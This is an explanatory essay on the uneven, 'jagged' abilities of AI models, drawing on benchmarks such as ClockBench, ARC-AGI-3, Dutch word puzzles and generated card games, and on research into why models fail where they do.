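ClockBench has 180 clock designs and asks four questions about each. The model must first decide whether the clock shows a possible time and read it. It must then add or subtract some time, turn one of the hands by a given angle, and convert the reading to other time zones. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that in the first round of tests, the median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would produce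 on a twelve-hour dial. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because it counts a three-minute error and a three-hour error as equally wrong.

### How fast weak spots close

When ClockBench launched in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol, read 66.7%. The gap between people and the best model shrank from 76 percentage points to 24, although the benchmark also changed somewhat.

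A model can score higher on a known weakness without improving as broadly as the score suggests. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025), who trained models further on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. There is no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement is this narrow. A good check would be to test it on pictures of clocks taken by people who had never seen the benchmark.

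Scores on visual puzzles rose even faster. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is the harder successor to the puzzles in DeepMind's worked example. The preview version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on it, and the February 2026 version scored 84.6%. The February version came only weeks after Morris and colleagues published that example, in which such puzzles were Gemini's weaker area. The cost of a similar score then fell. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* gives GPT-5.5's score as 85.0% at $1.87 per task, compared with $13.62 for Deep Think.

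Finding mistakes in furniture assembly is closer to an everyday task. The research organisation Epoch AI assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture incorrectly and photographed them at various stages. It gave models the 60 photographs, the official instructions and a zoom tool, and asked which step had gone wrong. The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 28% of the time. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was right 80% of the time, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*. With 60 photographs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, far too small to account for the difference.

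Mollick expects progress to come in such jumps, because companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back. They do not work on every weakness at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found clear acceleration in three after models that reason at length arrived in 2024. On those three, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, continued at its old pace. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it might have missed a modest change.

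The three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, and Epoch warns that other skills may not have sped up. If they haven't, unevenness between domains is growing even as particular weak spots disappear. Coey believes the gap between models' best and worst performance is widening, because the best keeps rising while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. He gives no measurements, and the gap narrowed in DeepMind's two-task example, but the choice of tasks could explain the disagreement.

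### The harness changes the profile

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software through which the tester runs it. The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, the third puzzle benchmark in the series. This benchmark places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

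ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference.

- The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep as it plays.
- The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

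The adapter affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

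OpenAI had argued in July that the standard set-up understated its models' abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI turned on two settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so a buyer can use it to compare them. The adapter is closer to what a developer gets by using OpenAI's service with those settings on. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% from the adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

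The harness also changes how uneven Astra appears. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. If the ARC-AGI-3 score is 62.7% instead, the same profile has a deep dip in learning unfamiliar games. The dip may be shallow compared with human performance, since ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

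Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a second case, in which Robocurve had a version of OpenAI's Astra control physical robot arms and stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts per setup is a small number, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. A tester who had seen only the first ten attempts might have reported that the model was clumsy.

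Morris and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their index compares a model without tools to people without tools, and they recommend also measuring whole systems, because those are what people use.

### Scores that rise together

Besides comparing one model's scores on different tests, researchers can ask whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If one combination captures nearly all of it, the benchmarks rank the models almost identically.

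The fall from 92% to 64% that Krakauer found needs a reference point, because a single component would capture 25% of the variation even if his four benchmarks were unrelated. If every pair of *k* benchmarks had the same correlation, *r*, the share would be

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

For four benchmarks, a share of 92% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, and 64% to about 0.52. If Krakauer's preliminary result holds up, scores that were once strongly correlated are now only moderately correlated.

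The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. If the comparison includes small models from 2023 and the largest from 2026, the newer ones will beat the older ones at nearly everything, so scores will correlate strongly across benchmarks. Among five leading models released in the same month, the differences are small, and the rankings may vary from one benchmark to another. A general factor is therefore much less useful for choosing between those five than Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models suggests.

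Even a perfect correlation is compatible with very uneven profiles. The table gives made-up *z* values for three models.

| | Mathematics | Legal reasoning | Reading clocks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.43 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.43 |
| Model C | 1.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 1.43 |

Model A is first on every test, B is second and C is third. Every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, and one component captures all the variation between the models. Yet each model is much better than the average person at mathematics and much worse at reading clocks. Correlations compare models with one another, so they do not depend on how well people do on each test. The jaggedness index compares each model with people.

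If real models had profiles this similar in shape, a tester could estimate a new model's whole uneven profile from a single test. A model with a *z* of 1.8 in mathematics, for example, would probably have about 0.3 in legal reasoning and −1.7 on clocks.

Some real results come close to this. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Their overall scores ranged from 29.1 to 71.0 out of 100, but all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed only five dishes. Both the strongest and the weakest model were poor at grasping, although the simulated robot's three-fingered hands may have contributed.

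Clock reading fits the pattern less well. On an earlier version of the ClockBench leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL Instruct came first with 39.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, scored 11.1%. GPT-5 Chat, a conversational version of the model, scored 32.8%. The furniture test also departs from the general ranking. Epoch estimated that the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3, was about seven months behind the leaders at spotting assembly errors, compared with 4.4 months on Epoch's overall measure.

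That overall measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, places models on one scale by combining many benchmarks. Epoch's report on acceleration describes how a scale of this kind works, using an index it built from mathematics tests. Each model has a single ability, *θ*. Each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the model answers correctly is

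1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and 73% when ability is one unit higher and *a* is 1. The formula implies that a model with more ability has a better chance on every question. It fits well when scores rise together, but under it a strong model's peculiar weakness counts as noise.

Scores by subject can show some of the unevenness that a single overall score hides. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166, to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 on Epoch's scale, so the unevenness within Astra's profile is small compared with the progress between generations.

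The gap of two or three points between Astra and Fable 5.1 may also be partly noise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 mini a score of 149, with an uncertainty range of about 146 to 155. If the other two models' scores are similarly uncertain, the gap does not establish which of them is better.

Choosing different benchmarks can reverse the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. On its Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67 and Fable 5.1 scored 70. So in early September 2026, Astra ranked as either the most capable model available or clearly behind Fable 5.1, depending on which tests a buyer consulted.

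## Predicting which tasks a model will fail

Uneven abilities do little harm if people know where the weak spots are. A firm can assign a driver who is terrible at parking to routes that don't require it, but it can't plan this way if it doesn't know which tasks the driver will fail.

Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 tasks, and all 10 failures are among the 20 tasks that require counting objects in a picture. A firm that gives those 20 tasks to people will see no failures in the other 80. Another model also fails 10 of the 100 tasks, but its failures follow no pattern. Whichever 20 tasks the firm gives to people, about one in ten of the rest will still go wrong.

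A predictor is anything a tester knows about a task before the model tries it, such as how hard people find it. One measure of a predictor's quality is the share of the variation in results that it explains, from 0% if it doesn't help to 100% if it identifies every success and failure. In the example, knowing whether a task involves counting explains only 44% of the variation, because the firm still doesn't know which half of the counting tasks will go wrong. A predictor can therefore be very useful even if its share is well below 100%. It also has to work on tasks that weren't used to choose it, because someone who searches long enough can find a pattern in almost any list of past failures.

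### Difficulty for people

Driving examiners assume that a learner who can handle a busy roundabout can handle a quiet one. The equivalent assumption about AI is that models fail mostly at tasks people find hard. Researchers use the term "difficulty concordance" for the agreement between how hard people find tasks and how often models fail them.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied whether human difficulty predicts model failures in several families of models from 2023 and earlier. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that users could rely on them to answer correctly. Early models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently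 overlooked the mistakes.

Dutch word puzzles provide more recent evidence. For *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors wrote puzzles with three clues that point to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table groups the puzzles by how many speakers solved them and gives the accuracy of three models on each group.

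| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on puzzles that more people solved. This pattern helps predict even Sol's failures, since just over half of its wrong answers were on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved. Without those puzzles, its error rate would drop from about 11% to 7%. But Sol still solved nearly three-quarters of them, so a tester could not assume that it would fail wherever all three people had failed.

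The number of people who solved a puzzle explains about 7% of the variation in Sol's results and 13% of the variation in GPT-4.1's. Three attempts are a crude measure of difficulty, so the true link between human and model difficulty is probably stronger. Some of the remaining variation is chance, which no predictor could explain.

Van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles and could not find a single reason for Sol's success on them. The better of the two annotators who attempted all 200 puzzles left 47 blank and gave a wrong word for only about 30. People mostly failed because they could not think of a word, which may be less of an obstacle for a model that has read Dutch Wikipedia, the source of the clues. A keyword search program found the right word for 69% of the puzzles when it could search the descriptions of 2,087 candidate words.

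Sol also failed about one attempt in twenty on puzzles that all three people had solved. This doesn't show that it is worse than people at easy puzzles. The group included only puzzles those three people had solved, so their score on it had to be 100%. A fourth person would probably have missed some.

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) found a weaker link between human and model difficulty in spelling. They used the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters and must include one particular letter in every word. The newspaper's data show how many of 10,000 solvers found each word. Tuck and Verma gave 58 puzzles to 39 combinations of model and settings, using versions of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025.

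The rank correlation between the words people missed and the words a model missed ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one ranking that the other explains, here 8% to 18%. Tuck and Verma write that 60% to 80% remains unexplained, but their correlations imply 82% to 92%.

Some of the failures look absurd. In the five puzzles where the word "data" was available, 91% of people found it, but the models missed it 94% of the time. Thirty of the 39 configurations used Qwen3, the weakest family in the study, which raises the average miss rate. But the models found "data" in only about 12 of 195 attempts, so even if Claude and GPT-5-mini accounted for all 12 successes, they missed it in about 33 of their 45 attempts.

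Tuck and Verma sort such words into groups, including words with doubled consonants, such as "illicit" and "annotation", and words with repeated letters, such as "papa". They suggest that models favour letter patterns that are common in ordinary text. If they are right, a tester could predict many failures from a word's spelling. But they formed the groups after seeing which words the models missed, so the pattern needs a test on new puzzles. Some misses may also have a simpler cause. The Qwen3 models ran with a setting that discourages repeating text already produced, which might have made words like "papa" less likely. People could also use hints that the models did not have, such as a grid showing how many words began with each letter.

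Models contain information about what people find hard, so a lack of it does not explain the weak link. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) tested 60 models with probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a problem's difficulty from the numbers inside a network as it processes the problem. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how hard people found problems from American mathematics contests. For GSM-8K, where the difficulty ratings came from the success rates of other language models, the best correlation was 0.58.

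Human difficulty was therefore easier to extract than model difficulty, although the two sets of problems also differ in other ways, and models' success rates may be noisier. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small mathematics model further, the human-difficulty signal grew stronger as the model improved, and the model-difficulty signal faded. A tester could use such a probe to estimate human difficulty without recruiting anyone, but the estimate would predict a model's failures only as well as human difficulty does. Asking models directly is not an easy substitute, because the difficulty ratings they gave Akimitsu's economics problems predicted their success poorly.

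### What people expect of a model

Most users have no data on how many people would fail a task. They see how a model answers one question and guess from that what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. The function takes a question and whether the model answered it correctly, and gives a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

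They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks from two benchmarks. The judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them. They then looked at how models performed on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than weaker models.

Suppose, for example, that people see a weak model fail at several things and give it only the simplest 20 of 100 tasks. They see a strong model solve a difficult problem, assume it will succeed at anything easier, and give it 60 of the tasks. Each correct answer is worth 1 point.

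| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 100 tasks | 40% | 80% |
| Tasks that people give it | 20 | 60 |
| Correct answers on those tasks | 19 (95%) | 51 (85%) |
| Net benefit if a mistake costs 1 point | 18 | 42 |
| Net benefit if a mistake costs 9 points | 10 | −30 |

When the penalty for mistakes is small, people benefit more from the strong model. When a mistake loses 9 points, a task is worth handing over only if the chance of success is above 90%. People handed the strong model many tasks below that threshold because its success on a hard problem led them to overestimate it. The weak model's failures were more like those of a weak student, so people judged it correctly.

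The strong model in the example could still be predictable. If all nine of its mistakes involved counting objects in pictures, a user who knew this could avoid them all. The loss comes from users applying to a model what they have learned about other people. This may also have happened to the consultants who got the brand case wrong with GPT-4, if its fluent work on other tasks led them to trust its choice of brand.

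People in the study judged models that are now several generations old, and they made each judgement after seeing a single answer. Someone who has used a model every day for a year may have learned where it fails, though the failures change with each new release. The result also concerns how well models do on the tasks people choose for them, so it doesn't give a share of variation to compare with those from the word puzzles.

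### Rated demands

A task can be hard for several reasons, and a single difficulty rating doesn't distinguish them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

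They rated the questions in three steps.

1. For each scale, they wrote a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions at each level.
2. They gave GPT-4o the rubric and a question and had it choose the level.
3. They repeated this for all 18 scales and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

One example is a puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. The rank correlation between those levels and GPT-4o's ratings was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

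To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one that scale measures. They calculate the model's accuracy at each level and fit the curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the rated demand as the difficulty. The model's ability is again the level at which it succeeds half the time. They repeat this for each scale to get the model's ability profile.

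Epoch estimates each question's difficulty from how models perform on it, whereas Zhou and colleagues take it from the rubric, so adding new models to their study doesn't change the scale. Adding hard questions shouldn't change a model's ability estimate either. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the questions dominated by natural-science knowledge correctly, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

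The simplest way to predict a failure is to compare the model's abilities with the task's demands on each scale. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2. The comparison also explains the failure, which a single average score could not do.

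To predict more accurately, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models. An assessor is a separate statistical program that estimates the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. These assessors use the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared them with assessors that use the question's text, either converted into a list of numbers that represent its meaning or given to a language model trained to make the prediction.

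Accuracy is a poor measure of how well an assessor predicts a model's failures. If a model gets 90% of questions right, an assessor that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without identifying any failures. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured discrimination, which is how well an assessor separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, and calibration, which is whether the model gets about 70% of questions right when the assessor gives them a 70% chance of success.

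On questions like those used in training, the assessor with demand ratings matched the best rival on discrimination and was considerably better calibrated. On unseen tasks and benchmarks, it was substantially better than the best rival. A prediction based only on the model's average score was well calibrated on familiar questions but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The assessor's performance on unseen tasks is direct evidence against the strong reading of the argument from jaggedness, because results on one set of tasks can help predict success on individual questions from another.

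A method can predict failures better than a rival and still not identify most of them. The unfamiliar tasks were also still text benchmark questions. Most of the benchmarks don't require spatial reasoning or understanding other minds, so there is little evidence on those scales. Zhou and colleagues note that predictions may be less accurate when a model's abilities are far above or below what the questions demand, which matters for models much stronger than the 15 they tested.

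The curve's formula also makes the predicted chance of success approach 100% as the demand falls. But the 2024 study found that models kept making mistakes on questions that people found easy. If a model fails a few questions at every level, the fitted curve will be too optimistic at the lowest levels, where users most want a guarantee. Even if the curve is right, a model with an ability of 4.3 is less reliable on easier questions than that number seems to imply. If the steepness of the curve, *a*, is 1, the model would have a 79% chance of success at level 3, and a 99% chance would require a demand 4.6 levels below its ability, which is below the bottom of the scale.

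The ratings are also too coarse to detect many small changes to a question. A problem about a baker with 6 boxes of rolls would get the same or nearly the same ratings as one with 7 boxes, so the assessor would give both about the same chance of success. If the model always solves one version and always fails the other, the ratings don't account for the difference. This difference is local jaggedness, and measuring it requires many similar tasks and enough attempts at each to rule out chance.

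### A smooth surface over similar games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) measured local jaggedness in card games. They wrote a program that generates two-player betting games similar to poker, in which players hold private cards and one player's gain is the other's loss. Because the games are new, a model cannot have memorised how to play them. In one, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, may pay to peek at an opponent's card, and loses points at the end for holding kings.

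The researchers described each game by five features, which they calculated from simulated play without using any language model's results:

- the number of different situations a player can face;
- how much the best move depends on what happens later in the game;
- how much it depends on who the opponent is;
- how much a player gains by planning around her own cards;
- how much a small departure from the best move costs.

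Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. For each game, the researchers estimated each model's strength, meaning how many chips it wins relative to the average of the twelve. They then calculated its local jaggedness, *J*, as follows.

1. Take the model's strength on a game, subtract its average strength over all 50 games, and divide by how widely payoffs in that game spread when both players move at random. This puts games with different stakes on one scale.
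2. Fit a smooth surface that predicts the result of step 1 from the five features. Predict each game using only the other 49.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. The difference is the residual, *r*.
4. Calculate *J* = √(variance of *r* − average squared measurement error), and set *J* to zero if the error is larger than the variance.

Step 4 is necessary because luck with the cards makes measured strength vary between games even if true strength doesn't. If the residuals have a variance of 0.05 and measurement error accounts for 0.03 of it, *J* is √0.02, or about 0.14. Repeated attempts at tasks similarly make it possible to separate chance from differences between tasks.

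The table gives results for seven of the twelve models. Its last column, R-squared, is the share of the variation in a model's strength across games that the surface predicts.

| Model | *J* | 95% interval for *J* | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.32 |
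| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.01 |

Llama, the weakest player, has both the highest *J* and the highest R-squared. Its strength varies so much between games that the largest unexplained jumps remain even though the surface predicts a larger share of the variation than for any other model. DeepSeek's strength varies so little across games that there is almost nothing to predict, and its R-squared is slightly negative, meaning the surface predicts its results a little worse than its own average would.

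For the leading models, the values of *J* are too small to establish that local jaggedness exists. Shadarevian and colleagues found in tests on artificial data that a model whose strength followed a smooth curve could get a *J* of 0.11, because the fitted surface missed part of the curve. That is as large as Astra's value and close to GPT-5.4's. The researchers write that their method can't resolve differences below about 0.1. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined the tournament in September and had only one opponent for most of the games, so their values are the least certain. The results for Llama and Qwen are more reliable, since they ranked first and second for jaggedness in each half when the researchers split the matches randomly in two.

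The surface predicts about a third of the variation in Astra's and GPT-5.4's strength, mostly because both gain on games where the best move depends on later play. Much of the rest may be luck rather than jaggedness. Among the eleven models other than Llama, luck accounts for roughly three-fifths of the measured model-specific variation between games. No surface could predict luck, so a third may be close to the maximum. This comparison is rough because the two figures are on different scales and luck affects some models' estimates more than others'.

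An R-squared of a third for game features doesn't show that they are better predictors than human difficulty, which explained 7% to 18% of the variance in the word studies. Strength on a game is an average over many matches, while the word-puzzle figures come from individual answers. Averages are easier to predict because much of the luck cancels out.

Like the general factor in benchmark scores, the games are better for ranking models than for predicting where a given model will fail. The researchers used the 50 games to predict the models' strengths in ten new games before any of the new matches took place, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. Six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, ranked the models similarly to the original 50.

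No people played the games, so the study doesn't show whether a jump in a model's strength would surprise anyone. The jaggedness index compares models with people, but *J* measures a model's strength relative to the other eleven models. Two games with similar values on all five features may also differ in some other way that matters, so a jump that looks random might be predictable with a sixth feature.

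Astra ranks first overall but did badly at an easy game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, in which both players learn who holds the queen. In theory, a player with the jack should bluff often, so that the opponent with the queen cannot safely fold. Astra worked out this strategy and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra's low score in this game comes from few matches and may be partly luck. But the five features could not have predicted these losses, because they describe the game and not the opponent, while anyone who knew that Llama never folded a queen could have.

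## Why models are uneven

The predictors in the card games and word puzzles show where a model tends to fail, but not why. Knowing the cause is more useful because it also gives a tester reason to expect failures on untried tasks. Causes are easiest to see in a model small enough for one person to build.

### A puzzle solver that cannot finish

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides the tiles until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve it. A conventional program first solved a million randomly shuffled boards. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one for each tile moved and a full stop at the end, and the model learned to predict the next symbol.

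The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It had not memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The cause is that Bhatia chose the training boards at random. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would contain, on average, a third of one. Every training solution ended with the move that completes the puzzle, but only after a long series of other moves. The training data almost certainly included no solution that began with a nearly finished board.

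Testing the model on random boards would correctly put its accuracy on them at 99.9%, but would almost never turn up one of the easy boards it fails on. Someone who knew how Bhatia shuffled the boards could have guessed the weak spot without running any tests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* builds a theory on the general idea that a model is unreliable where its training had gaps. That idea is harder to apply to commercial models, whose training data is far more varied and mostly secret.

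### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training should still affect how the model performs when people use it for other tasks. They predicted that a model would do worse on tasks that rarely appear in text, and worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text.

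Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The researchers told GPT-4 which shift a message used, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. It got 82% right at a shift of 1, 2% at a shift of 2 and 76% at a shift of 3. It also got at least 50% right at a shift of 13, but less than 3% at each of the remaining shifts.

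These three shifts appear most often on the web. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could also decode a shift of 2, because the method is the same. To a tester who didn't know how common each shift was, the result would look like local jaggedness.

McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in GPT-4's accuracy on other tasks.

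| Task | More common version | Rarer version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shifted message | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | A similar made-up formula: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

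Sorting numbers provides a check on this explanation. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If frequency matters, models should show a large gap between the two orders when sorting words and little or no gap when sorting numbers, and the researchers found this pattern. But frequency doesn't explain everything. GPT-4 did better at cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, even though 13 is by far the most common of the three in the web text the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

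The likelihood of the answer mattered too. When decoding messages with a shift of 13, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time if the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was a jumble of words. A cipher has only one correct answer, so how natural that answer sounds should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, by which the most probable answer is the one that maximises

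P(coded message | answer) × P(answer).

The first term is the chance that the answer, once encoded, would give the message, and the second is how common the answer is as text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. Suppose instead that the first term is 20 times as high for the correct sentence as for a rival, but the rival is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The rival is then five times as likely to be chosen as the answer. The researchers don't claim that a model does this calculation, only that its training pushes it towards similar behaviour. GPT-4 decoded one message, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

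Newer models usually reason at length before answering, but GPT-4 did not. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored nearly the same on common and rare versions of the tasks, including 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

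The gap between common and rare versions also reappeared when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. A model can therefore score near 100% on easy versions of a task and still have a weakness that shows up on harder ones.

Evidence from 2026 is less controlled. ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, where both scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. As in the cipher errors, a familiar pattern displaced a correct but unfamiliar one. GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on these games,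 so the problem may be smaller in newer models.

### Tasks with automatic checks

Predicting text is only the first stage of training. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the year's major new stage. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that this is what makes progress jagged. A model can practise a task in this way only if the task is

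- resettable, so that the model can start again;
- efficient, so that it can make many attempts;
- rewardable, so that a program can score each attempt.

Mathematics problems with known answers and code with automatic tests meet all three conditions. For other tasks, such as strategy or creative work, a model has to rely on imitating examples or on skills learned elsewhere. In April 2026, Karpathy pointed out that OpenAI's paid coding agent could spend an hour reorganising a large program while its free voice mode got simple questions wrong (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*). That comparison mixes differences between tasks with differences between models, because Karpathy also thought the voice mode ran on an older, neglected model.

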